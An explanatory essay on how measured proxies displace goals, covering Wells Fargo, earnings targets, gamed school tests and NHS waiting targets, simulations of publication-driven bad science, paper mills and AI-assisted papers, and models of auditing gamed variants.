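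Tayler and Michael Harris applied this research to business scandals in a Harvard Business Review article. Their main case is Wells Fargo, an American bank whose strategy was to build long relationships with customers. It tracked this by counting how many products each customer had, and its chief executive's slogan was "Eight is great". Employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. In early 2017, after the scandal broke, credit card applications were 42 percent lower than a year earlier.

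The measure clearly displaced the goal at Wells Fargo, but the case is weak evidence of surrogation, in which people mistake the measure for the goal. Employees who opened accounts in secret could hardly have believed they were building relationships with customers. Those under investigation most often blamed pressure from their superiors, and the bank paid bonuses for sales. Gaming explains most of the employees' behavior without surrogation, except perhaps among the executives who set the targets.

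Harris and Tayler describe a more careful use of a measure at Intermountain Healthcare, an American hospital group. Most lower back pain goes away by itself, so the group began to track whether doctors waited four weeks before ordering scans or more invasive treatment. Doctors helped design the strategy, and the group did not tie their pay to the measure. It set the target at 80 percent because some patients need treatment immediately, and doctors could have met a 100 percent target only by making those patients wait. The article has no comparison group, so it can't establish how much each choice helped.

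### Company earnings

A company's earnings are a proxy too. Accountants intended them as a concrete measure of income as the economist John Hicks had defined it, the amount a company could pay out without becoming less valuable. But managers can raise this year's earnings by spending less on research, because accounting rules usually count research as an immediate cost, while any benefit appears years later.

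Many executives say they would give up some of their company's value to meet earnings targets. In 2005 the economists John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published a survey of 401 financial executives. If their company was about to miss an earnings target, 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project even at a small loss of value. 78 percent said they would give up some value to make earnings smoother. The survey didn't measure how much value companies actually lose this way.

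Chief executives receive part of their pay in shares and options that they cannot sell until a set date, when these *vest*. An executive with a lot of shares about to vest has more reason to care about this year's share price. In a 2017 paper, Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found that companies invested less in research and equipment in years when more of the chief executive's shares and options vested. In those years, the companies were also more likely to narrowly beat analysts' forecasts.

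The pattern might arise because boards time vesting to fit their investment plans. The researchers therefore used the vesting schedules of grants made several years earlier, and the pattern remained, which is good evidence that short-term rewards change investment. It is less certain whether the change does harm, because some of the missing projects may have been wasteful.

The finance economist Steven Kaplan raised a broader objection in 2018. Critics have accused American companies of short-termism since around 1980. If they were right, Kaplan argued, the neglected investment should have hurt profits by then, but American corporate profits were close to record levels. Those profits make a very large loss unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible, because profits might have been higher with more investment, and they can be high for other reasons, such as weak competition. Earnings targets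 do seem to redirect some spending, but the evidence that they have displaced long-run value across the economy is weak.

### School tests

Schools allow a more direct check on the goal, because pupils often take two tests in the same subject and only one has consequences. If teachers have improved pupils' reading, scores should rise on both.

In 1996 Chicago began to put low-scoring schools on probation and make some low-scoring pupils repeat a year. The economist Brian Jacob found in a 2005 paper that reading and mathematics scores rose sharply on the test the city used for these decisions, compared with both the earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. Younger pupils also took a state test that had no such consequences, and the policy did not raise their scores on it. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the city's test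 and from pupils trying harder on it.

In a 1998 study, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron found an even clearer gap in Kentucky, where the state rewarded or penalised schools according to its own test. Fourth-grade reading scores on that test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, which would be an extraordinary improvement in two years. But Kentucky's fourth-graders made no progress on a national reading test that had no consequences for schools.

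Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't matter, but that would lower scores in both years and would not by itself hide an improvement. The two tests also cover somewhat different material, so some of the missing gains may have been real learning that the second test did not measure. But teachers want pupils to be able to read anything, and an improvement that disappears with a different set of questions is of little use.

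These results fit the definition of displacement because the proxy rose while the goal stalled, but they do not show that pupils became worse readers. The losses may have been in other subjects, since Jacob also found that Chicago's teachers moved time away from science and social studies, as the multitask model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a more extreme case, a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test.

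### Gaming in the English health service

English hospitals provide the best evidence on both the benefits and the harms of a target. In the early 2000s the government rated about 600 National Health Service (NHS) organisations each year, giving them up to three stars based heavily on waiting times. Bevan and Hood (2006) call this regime "targets and terror".

Reported waiting times improved substantially. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for a planned admission to hospital. In the rest of the UK, which had no star ratings, 10 percent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland had been waiting that long.

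Some of this improvement was not real. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their records, changing many response times from between eight and nine minutes to just under eight. The services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10 percent of their emergency calls in this category and others more than half.

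Hospitals found several ways to shorten recorded waits in A&E. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring them. Some left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept the ambulances from answering other calls. Patients were also supposed to reach a hospital bed within twelve hours, so some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

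Patient surveys give some idea of how large the distortion was. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients had spent less than four hours in A&E, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed recalled doing so, up from 69 percent two years earlier. The improvement was therefore probably real in part, but smaller than the official statistics suggested.

One hospital had a target for how soon new patients at its eye clinic got their first appointment. It met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. New and returning patients competed for the same doctors' time, like the two tasks in the multitask model.

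Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because no one audited the data systematically. In the studies they review, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations had gamed their figures. They suggest making monitoring less predictable, so that managers know the purpose of a target but not exactly when and how inspectors will check it.

### Deaths and the four-hour target

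*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) examines whether the A&E target was good for patients. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of patients within four hours, and the government lowered this to 95 percent in 2010. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed it in a given week also paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average patient.

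The target applied to every hospital, and there were no systematic records of waits from before 2004, so the researchers had no obvious comparison. They relied instead on the unusually large number of patients who left A&E just before the four-hour mark. They fitted a smooth curve to the waits of patients who left within three hours or after nearly seven, and used it to estimate how long everyone in between would have waited without the target. They then compared admissions, costs and deaths with those expected for the same mix of patients.

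As in the accounts of gaming, the target distorted admission decisions. Gruber and colleagues found that it raised the probability of admission by 4.6 percentage points. The extra patients did not receive more procedures or spend more time in hospital overall, which suggests that hospitals admitted many of them only to meet the target. The extra admissions still raised government payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5 percent.

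But the four-hour target also shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and by 59 minutes for those whose waits it brought under four hours. 30-day mortality fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 percent, and one-year mortality fell by about 3 percent. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that the target prevented around 15,000 deaths in 2012–13.

Faster treatment and extra admissions could each have saved these lives, so the researchers looked for groups in which the target changed one more than the other. The target shortened waits most for patients with the most severe diagnoses, without raising their admissions more than other patients', and deaths fell most in this group. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions but shortened waits about as much as usual, and the reduction in deaths was no smaller. Both comparisons suggest that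 faster treatment saved the lives.

The estimate depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the patients whom staff hurried through were similar to those who still waited more than four hours. The two groups were similar in age and equally likely to have arrived by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimated benefit too small if anything. The second assumption is that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. The researchers found no sign that staff neglected these patients to help those close to the limit, although staff did delay some newly arrived patients who were likely to need longer stays.

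The study is strong evidence that this target saved lives despite the distortions, but it doesn't prove that the whole regime of targets did more good than harm. It covers only A&E patients, so it could not detect harm to anyone else, such as a patient whose operation the hospital had cancelled. It also examined a period several years after most of the gaming that Bevan and Hood describe.

Other research broadly suggests that speed matters. A study of more than five million English patients found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission, according to Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die*. Evidence about targets in other countries is mixed. Research funded by the Health Research Council of New Zealand linked a six-hour target there to hundreds fewer deaths. Open Forum reports that a four-hour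 rule reduced crowding in a study of 16 Australian hospitals, but the study could not determine whether fewer patients died.

### When a target serves its goal

The eye clinic and the A&E departments belonged to the same health service and were under similar pressure. Both kinds of target led to gaming, but they differed in what people did and gave up to meet them. Hospitals met the A&E target largely by treating patients sooner, which is good for patients. The main shortcut, admitting people who did not need it, wasted money but apparently caused no deaths. The eye clinic met its target by taking appointments away from people who were already at risk of going blind.

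A target is therefore likely to serve its goal if the easiest way to meet it also advances the goal, and if the work people drop to meet it is less important or has its own target. The amount of gaming is a poor guide to whether a target serves its goal, because a hospital could meet a harmful target with honest records, as the eye clinic may have done.

The easiest way to meet a target can also change. English hospitals last met the four-hour target in 2013–14, when 95.7 percent of patients left A&E within four hours. According to the National Audit Office, the figure fell to 70.8 percent in 2022–23 and had recovered only to 74.9 percent by 2025–26. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that patients occupied 92 percent of general and acute beds in 2025–26. In April 2026, patients who were well enough to leave used about one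 in seven bed days.

A patient who needs a bed cannot leave A&E until one is free, and A&E staff can do little about that. They can much more easily speed up patients with minor problems, who will go home anyway. The target counts all patients equally, and helping someone who has already waited more than four hours does not improve the result. In 2026 Ian Higginson, president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, complained that staff were "being asked to focus on the least sick patients" to improve the headline figures, The Spectator Australia reported. About 10 percent of patients in major and specialist A&E departments waited twelve hours or more in 2025–26. The target's definition was the same as when it saved lives, but hurrying patients with minor problems probably prevents far fewer deaths than hurrying severely ill ones did.

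Paying for short bursts of performance seems to make this worse. In March 2025 the NHS in England offered hospital trusts £150 million for meeting or improving on their A&E targets that month. One trust raised its four-hour figure by more than 20 percentage points between February and March. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (2025) found that trusts with such sudden improvements were the most likely to fall back steeply once they had the money.

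A similar scheme in March 2026 offered £80 million and covered twelve-hour waits as well as four-hour ones. In *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026), the Royal College of Emergency Medicine welcomed slightly shorter waits but said that the scheme had missed the mark. In June 2026 the college still called on the government to adhere to the four-hour standard, but also to give priority to the patients who wait longest for a bed.

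## How publication counts select research methods

Hospital managers deliberately changed what they did to meet the four-hour target, but a count of published papers can change how a whole field does research even if nobody tries to raise the count. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, demonstrated this with a simulation in which all researchers are honest and no laboratory changes its methods on purpose. The field's methods still change because laboratories that publish more train more of the next generation of researchers.

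The argument requires only that laboratories differ in their methods, that the differences affect who gets a job, and that students learn their methods from supervisors and other successful researchers. In the terms of the Price equation, methods then covary with the number of copies they leave. Competition for jobs is strong. Smaldino and McElreath cite figures showing that evolutionary biologists hired by the French research organisation CNRS had an average of 12.5 papers when hired in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

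### A careful and a careless laboratory

The simulated field has 100 laboratories, and each has two traits. *Power* is the probability that it gets a positive result when the hypothesis it tests is true. *Effort*, on a scale from 1 to 100, is how rigorous its methods are. Rigorous work takes longer, so the probability that a laboratory starts a study in any time step is

research rate = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

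Only 10 percent of the hypotheses are true. When a hypothesis is false, the laboratory still gets a positive result with probability

false-positive rate = power ÷ (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

Power covers the whole investigation, including the choice of analysis and the statistical test. A laboratory that declared every hypothesis true would have a power of 1 and a false-positive rate of 1, however much effort it made.

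Journals accept every positive result and no negative ones, and each paper earns one unit of credit. At the end of each step, the computer draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one with the most credit founds a new laboratory, which inherits its parent's power and effort with occasional small random changes.

The table compares two laboratories that both have a power of 0.8.

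| | Effort 75 | Effort 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies per step | 0.625 | 0.800 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 27% |
| True findings per step | 0.050 | 0.064 |
| False findings per step | 0.028 | 0.192 |
| Papers per step | 0.078 | 0.256 |
| Share of papers that are false | 36% | 75% |

The careless laboratory publishes 3.3 times as many papers as the careful one. It runs only 1.28 times as many studies, so most of the difference comes from getting a positive result in 32 percent of its studies instead of 12.5 percent.

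The careless laboratory also makes slightly more true discoveries per step, but it produces less durable knowledge because its papers are less reliable. Three in four of them report false results, so someone who checks them before building on them has to test four, on average, to find a true result, compared with about 1.6 from the careful laboratory.

The careless laboratory's small lead in true discoveries also depends on assuming that effort does not affect power. In practice, researchers often save effort by using smaller samples, which miss more real effects. If the careless laboratory detected only 60 percent of true hypotheses, it would make 0.048 true discoveries per step, slightly fewer than the careful one.

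### The decline in the simulation

Smaldino and McElreath first let power change while effort stayed constant. Power and the false-positive rate both rose to 100 percent, so every study gave a positive result. They call this unrealistic because no laboratory could get away with it. They then held power at 0.8, as if journals enforced it, and let effort change, starting at 75. Effort fell, and false discoveries became much more common. At the lowest possible effort, the formulas give a false-positive rate of 67 percent, and 88 percent of papers are false. Each laboratory then publishes 0.68 papers per step, almost nine times as many as at the start.

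Replication, in which one laboratory repeats another's study, did not stop effort from collapsing, even though Smaldino and McElreath made the conditions for it very favourable. In their model, journals published every replication, whatever the result, and gave it half the credit of a new finding. A laboratory gained 0.1 units when another confirmed its result and lost 100 when a replication failed. When the researchers fixed replications at 25 or even 50 percent of all studies, effort fell more slowly but eventually reached its minimum.

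In Smaldino and McElreath's model, new laboratories copy the most successful ones, which are not typical. Suppose a careful laboratory publishes 9 papers in its lifetime and has a 10 percent chance of one failed replication, while a careless one publishes 22 and has a 50 percent chance. If a failed replication subtracts 100 points, careful laboratories average 9 − 10 = −1 and careless ones 22 − 50 = −28. But the next laboratory copies the best of ten, and as Smaldino told Science News in *Blame bad incentives for bad science*, "Not everyone gets caught." If five of the ten are careless, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of them will avoid a failed replication and finish first with 22. Smaldino and McElreath found the same pattern when they compared laboratories with efforts of 75 and 15. With enough replication, the careful group had the higher average, but the highest scorers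 were still careless.

Weaker selection would change this. If the committee in the example ruled out everyone with a failed replication and then chose at random from the rest, 4.5 careful and 2.5 careless laboratories would remain on average, and about 64 percent of new laboratories would copy careful ones. A penalty for bad work is therefore much less effective when a field gives nearly all its rewards to those with the most papers.

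### Sixty years of low statistical power

Smaldino and McElreath tested the argument on real research by collecting 44 reviews of *statistical power*, the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. The reviews covered papers published in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. Jacob Cohen had shown in 1962 that most psychology studies had too little power, and methodologists had repeated the warning ever since. Across the reviews, average power to detect a small effect (a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups) was only 0.24, which means such studies would miss about three in four small effects. Power did not rise over the period, and the year of publication explained about 0.1 percent of the variation.

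Statistical power stayed flat, which fits the view that advice cannot change methods when careers reward ignoring it. It is weaker support for the model, which predicts that methods deteriorate. Low power could also persist for simpler reasons, since large samples are expensive and many researchers misunderstand statistics. Smaldino and McElreath call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and note that misunderstandings producing positive results are far more common than those that hurt careers.

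Replication projects have since confirmed that many published findings are unreliable. In the best-known project, 270 researchers repeated a hundred psychology studies and replicated the results of 39 (Smaldino, 2022). The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) repeated 47 biomedical experiments, and between 15 and 45 percent of them replicated, depending on the criterion. Neither project can show whether reliability has fallen over time, because each measured it only once.

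The trend in psychology has since improved. In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* (2025), Paul Bogdan examined about 240,000 papers and counted significant results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, the ones that most often fail to replicate. Their share fell from about 32 percent early in the 2010s to about 26 percent in 2024, and samples grew. The share would also be about 26 percent if every study had 80 percent power and every effect were real, but real papers mix strong and weak studies, so the match does not prove that power has reached 80 percent. The decline does suggest that a field can improve its methods while its members still compete on publications. Psychology probably improved because journals and reviewers began to demand larger samples and more open data.

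### When careful work can win

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed one assumption of the original model and got a much more hopeful result. Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories pick hypotheses blindly, as if from a bag. But researchers who read widely and develop good theories can choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. In Stewart and Plotkin's main example, the share of true hypotheses rises with effort from 1 percent towards 25 percent:

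share true = (0.01 + 0.25 × (effort − 1)) ÷ effort

Journals still publish only positive results, but effort now produces more of them because true hypotheses usually test positive. The table applies their formulas to a laboratory that detects every true hypothesis and where effort still slows research.

| Effort | Hypotheses that are true | False-positive rate | Papers per step | Papers that are false |
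|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22% | 5% | 0.210 | 14% |
| 3 | 17% | 6% | 0.199 | 23% |
| 2 | 13% | 8% | 0.186 | 34% |
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 1.000 | 99% |

A laboratory that gradually cuts its effort from 7 publishes less, so selection by paper count keeps effort high. This depends on good hypotheses taking work to find. If a quarter of hypotheses were true whatever the laboratory did, cutting effort from 7 to 3 would raise output from 0.237 to 0.267 papers per step, and effort would decline as in the original model. The simulations gave the same result.

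The bottom row shows the weakness of this result. A laboratory that makes no effort and declares everything true publishes almost five times as much as the careful one. Good science survives in the model because effort changes by only one unit at a time, so no laboratory can go directly from 7 to 1. Stewart and Plotkin acknowledge that the bad outcome is always stable too, so which outcome a field reaches depends on where it starts. They also acknowledge that low-effort publication is probably a danger in every field.

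Replication can help keep effort high, though it failed to in the original model. In one simulation, good hypotheses alone did not keep effort high, but adding a replication rate of 10 percent did. The rate had to be imposed as a policy. When laboratories could vary how much they replicated, replication nearly disappeared, because a new finding earned more credit than a replication.

The two models therefore differ in their assumptions about effort. In the original, more effort only reduces false positives, which does not raise the paper count. In Stewart and Plotkin's, it also produces more true positives and so raises the count, which means the proxy and the goal rise together over much of the range. Neither paper measures which assumption is closer to the truth. Stewart and Plotkin's model is probably the better fit for fields with strong theories, and the original for fields that search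 large datasets for any association.

### Lotteries, peer review and negative results

Hiring committees are unlikely to stop counting papers soon. Newly hired cognitive psychologists in Canada averaged 10 papers in 2006–2011 and 28 by 2016. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) reports these figures and examines whether journals and funders, which can act faster, could protect research methods while hiring stayed the same.

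In this version of the model, a laboratory inherits its false-positive rate directly, and the initial rate is 5 percent. Each laboratory starts with enough money for ten studies and needs grants to run more. A funder can give each grant to the applicant with the most papers, the one with the lowest false-positive rate, or one drawn at random.

Awarding grants by lottery slowed the decline but in the long run was no better than funding the most published applicants. A lottery stops grants from selecting for paper counts but doesn't select for anything else, so selection in hiring still determines the outcome. Funding the most rigorous applicant kept false discoveries rare, at least when grants were small enough that laboratories had to keep applying. With very large grants, a laboratory lucky enough to win one early could publish carelessly for the rest of its life.

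Real funders cannot measure rigour that well, but the simulations suggest they may not have to. Awarding a fifth of the grants to the most rigorous laboratories and the rest by lot helped. So did a *modified lottery*, which first excludes applicants who fall below a standard. Excluding only those with false-positive rates above 30 percent often cut the share of false papers by 60 percent compared with a pure lottery. That standard is lenient, but a funder that applied it with a checklist would introduce another proxy, which laboratories could learn to satisfy without being more careful.

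Changes to journal practices did much less by themselves. Peer review reduced false discoveries only when reviewers caught nearly all errors. Very good but imperfect review made the published literature more reliable without making laboratories more careful, because those that submitted the most positive results still published the most. Publishing negative results helped only when they counted almost as much as positive ones. Both reforms worked far better alongside funding for rigour.

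These results are probably too favourable, because the 2019 model assumes that rigour does not slow research. If journals accepted every result, positive or negative, all laboratories with money in that model would publish equally often, and carelessness would bring no advantage. In the 2016 model, the laboratory with an effort of 10 would still publish more, at 0.8 papers per step against 0.625 for the one with an effort of 75. Its advantage would shrink from 228 percent to 28 percent, but selection would still favour it. Smaldino and colleagues expect that their reforms would help less if rigour slowed output, but they left this effect out, partly because nobody knows how large it is.

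### Australia's payment per paper

Models can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how strong it is in practice. Australia provides a partial test. From 1995, the government distributed some university research funding by a formula that included the number of publications, regardless of quality. By 2002, a journal article earned a university about 3,300 Australian dollars, whether it appeared in *Nature* or in a little-read journal.

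Butler (2004), in *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, sorted the journals in a major citation index into four groups by how often other papers cited them. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, Australian universities' share of the world's papers rose by 28 percent in the most cited group, 15 percent in the second and 55 percent in the third, and doubled in the least cited. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organisation, which were not funded through the universities' publication-count formula, showed no comparable turning point. New universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers had risen no faster than before.

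This comparison is good evidence that the funding system raised output, mostly in weaker journals. It is harder to show that research got worse. Butler had earlier reported, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, that Australia fell from sixth to tenth of eleven countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993. But universities only began reporting publications in 1993, and the formula did not count them until 1995.

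Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with data for more years and reached the opposite conclusion. Australia's output and the quality of its research, measured by citations, both increased after the reform. They argue that if such funding affects quality at all, the effect is positive.

Butler replied that universities had known about the policy and started responding before it took effect. According to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings publications* (Purnell, 2019), Butler also rejected the assumption that papers in low-impact journals must be poor research, and pointed out that Australians had published more in the best journals too, although that output grew more slowly. Anticipation could explain some of the early rise in output, but it explains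 less convincingly a fall in citation rank that was complete by 1993, since citations take years to accumulate.

The two sides may also be describing different quantities. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers in strong journals, with 8 citations each, and 100 in weak journals, with 2 each. If the first group grows by 28 percent and the second doubles, total citations rise from 1,000 to 1,424, but the average falls from 5 to 4.3 per paper, even though nobody has written a worse paper or given up a good one. Butler's figures for the four groups of journals are therefore compatible with an improvement in Australian research and do not establish displacement.

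Evidence from other countries suggests that the design of a payment affects what researchers publish, though it is just as contested. Norway introduced a similar scheme in 2006 but gave more points for better publication outlets. Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2018), in *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior*, report that Norway's output rose, citation impact stayed level and researchers did not shift to the weakest journals. The review *Science of science* (2022) attributes the contrast with Australia to the extra points for better outlets. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* argues that the comparison's evidence does not support its conclusion that Norway's system worked better.

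In Indonesia, promotion rules from 2012 and 2014 encouraged academics to publish more in international sources but treated conference papers, which are usually quicker and easier to publish, like journal articles. Conference papers' share of Indonesian output then rose far above the global norm and above that of any other country in South East Asia. Purnell checked several explanations and thinks the most likely one is that academics were responding to the rules.

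Researchers at some Italian universities seem to have gamed the national assessment, which penalised universities for each paper that their professors failed to submit. Abramo and colleagues looked at professors who had published nothing in 2004–2010 but began to publish after the government announced the rules. At some universities, an unusually large share of these professors' papers were co-authored only with colleagues from the same university, which suggests that productive researchers were adding their colleagues' names as a favour.

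These studies measure how people and universities responded to money within a few years. None tests the slower process in Smaldino and McElreath's model, in which methods spread from supervisors to students, and none measures whether the findings were true. *Introduction: Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?* notes that several reviews found little convincing evidence of cause and effect even for those short-term responses.

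### The h-index

Committees that distrust a simple count often use the *h-index*, the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. A researcher has an h-index of 12 if twelve of their papers have at least twelve citations each, but they don't have thirteen papers with at least thirteen. The index should be harder to inflate than a simple count because it gives no credit for uncited papers, but researchers can still raise it by citing themselves. Smaldino and McElreath describe an experiment in which a group posted six fake papers that cited its members' work. Google Scholar indexed the fakes, and the members' h-indices rose dramatically.

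In *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner (2021) used millions of papers in biology, computer science, economics and physics to test how well the h-index tracks scientific awards, and found that the correlation had fallen substantially. They link the decline to changes in authorship. Papers with hundreds or thousands of authors have become more common, and each author gets full credit for all of a paper's citations. An index that divides the citations among the authors stayed much more closely correlated with awards.

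Awards are also a proxy, and award committees may favour famous people. The falling correlation is a good reason to stop using the h-index to compare individuals. It does not mean that physics has declined, because a physicist who joins a thousand-author experiment gets a high h-index without doing worse science.

### Paper mills and AI-assisted papers

In Stewart and Plotkin's model, careful laboratories can withstand gradual corner-cutting, but not a competitor that makes no effort at all. *Paper mills*, businesses that sell authorship of papers that are often fabricated or copied from a template, come close to being such a competitor. Unlike the laboratories in the models, they and their customers act deliberately.

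Reese Richardson, Luís Amaral and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, while the scientific literature doubled about every fifteen years. Some of that growth may come from more people looking for fakes, but a difference this large is hard to explain by detection alone. Baptiste Scancar, Jennifer Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles and used it to screen 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The model flagged almost 10 percent as similar to paper-mill products. Many of the flagged papers could be genuine, because genuine papers greatly outnumber fake ones and even a small error rate on them would produce many false alarms.

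Language models have made it easier for honest researchers to write papers too. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) looked for words such as "delves" that suddenly became more common in biomedical abstracts after ChatGPT's release. They concluded that researchers had used a language model on at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts published in 2024. The true share was probably higher, because the method misses text without these words.

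*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used about two million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) to measure the effect of language models on output. Researchers who appeared to have adopted the models then posted about a third more papers on one large server and over 50 percent more on two others. The gains were especially large for researchers who were probably not native English speakers, so some of the extra papers may be good work that the language barrier had held back.

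The same study found that among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to. A reviewer who used polished writing as a quick sign of careful research would now be misled, although the study does not establish that AI made the research itself worse.

Faster writing alone would not strengthen selection for careless methods. If AI doubled every laboratory's output, the careless laboratory in the first example would publish 0.512 papers per step and the careful one 0.156, which is still a ratio of 3.3. But the number of false papers would double, and reviewers would have twice as much to read. Selection would become stronger if AI saved more time on careless studies than on careful ones.

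The growth of one kind of study suggests that publication counts have begun to select research methods. The US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is free to download, and anyone can use it to test whether one of hundreds of variables is associated with one of many diseases. Tulsi Suchak, Matt Spick and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that followed this single-factor formula. Researchers published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Of 28 such papers about depression, only 13 had findings that remained statistically significant after a standard correction for the number of associations tested.

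Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills were involved, but they could not determine how individual papers were written. The papers' low effort is easier to establish, since depression has many interacting causes and testing one factor at a time takes little thought about which hypotheses are plausible. Even if a paper's data are real and its calculations correct, it can still be part of a search that produces many false positives, much as in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

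## How slow outcomes can correct a proxy

A careless research method can spread if other laboratories copy it before anyone finds out that its results are wrong. A later discovery may still limit the damage, depending on how soon it comes and what people do about the copies. Firms, breeders and regulators can bring the goal back into selection in other ways, such as judging whole groups or changing the measure, but these also have to keep up with the copying.

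### How often to audit

An audit checks a candidate against the goal itself, or against a much better measure of it than the proxy. For someone who plans ahead, gaming stops paying when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from gaming

If gaming earns 10 and auditors catch 1 percent of those who do it, any penalty above 1,000 should deter it. The economist Gary Becker made this argument about crime in 1968, and it implies that severe penalties can replace frequent audits. But an employer can take away only so much. If the worst penalty is losing a job worth 200, auditors have to catch more than 5 percent.

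Selection works differently, because penalties cannot deter a research method or a computer program. A variant that games the proxy can spread if others copy it before an audit catches it. Suppose each variant has a 1 percent chance of being audited per period, audits always detect gaming, and others copy a variant after 20 periods. A variant that games the proxy then has a 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, chance of being copied before it is caught. A harsher penalty would not change that chance, because an audit can do no more than remove the variant.

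Now suppose an honest variant leaves one successor after 20 periods, and a gamed one leaves two if nobody has caught it. The gamed variant then leaves 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 successors on average. Gaming would grow from one variant in a thousand to almost half of them in 14 rounds of copying. It declines only if

advantage × (1 − audit chance)ⁿ < 1

where *n* is the number of periods before copying. With a twofold advantage, the audit chance must exceed 3.4 percent per period if copying takes 20 periods, 13 percent if it takes 5, and 50 percent if it takes only 1. Audits therefore have to speed up roughly in proportion to copying. A smaller advantage is easier to control. If gamed variants leave only 10 percent more successors, an audit chance of 0.5 percent is enough at 20 periods.

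Auditing just before copying takes fewer checks than auditing at random times. Checking a little over half of the variants just before copying stops a twofold advantage, whereas random audits at 3.4 percent per period add up to about 0.7 checks per honest variant. However, people who know when an inspection is coming can prepare for it, as some English hospitals did by bringing in extra staff. Auditors who face both problems could check just before copying but choose at random whom to check.

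### Withdrawing the copies

These figures are based on audits that give immediate results. Suppose instead that it takes 100 periods to learn whether a variant served the goal, and only 20 to copy it. A gamed variant with a twofold advantage will have 32 descendants before auditors reach their first verdict, even if they check every variant. Removing the original then achieves almost nothing unless the auditors also withdraw its copies.

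Withdrawing every copy of a gamed variant as soon as auditors catch one helps even when audits give immediate answers. The table compares this with removing only the copies that auditors catch. It starts with one gamed variant that doubles every 20 periods, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of an audit in each period.

| Rounds of copying | Average number, removing only those caught | Average number, withdrawing all |
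|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 0.06 |

The more a variant spreads, the more chances auditors have to find one of its copies. So an audit rate that was far too low on its own is enough to stop each gamed variant from spreading far, although new ones will keep appearing.

Withdrawal requires a record of who copied what, and it makes mistakes more harmful. If an audit wrongly condemns one honest variant in a thousand, a family of 1,000 honest copies will have a false alarm about once every 100 periods, and all of them will be withdrawn. A second check before withdrawal would prevent most of these losses. Some copies are also very hard to withdraw. A journal can retract a paper, but the author's former students will still use the methods they learned. Replication in Smaldino and McElreath's model had this weakness, since a failed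 replication penalized one laboratory but not its offspring.

### Muir's hens

Judging whole groups can also correct a proxy. A farmer who keeps hens in shared cages wants many eggs from each cage, and the number each hen lays is an obvious proxy. But a hen may lay more because she bullies the others. Suppose a gene makes its carrier lay 10 more eggs a year and each of her eight cage mates lay 2 fewer. Breeding from the best individual layers would spread the gene, although it lowers the cage's output by 6 eggs a year.

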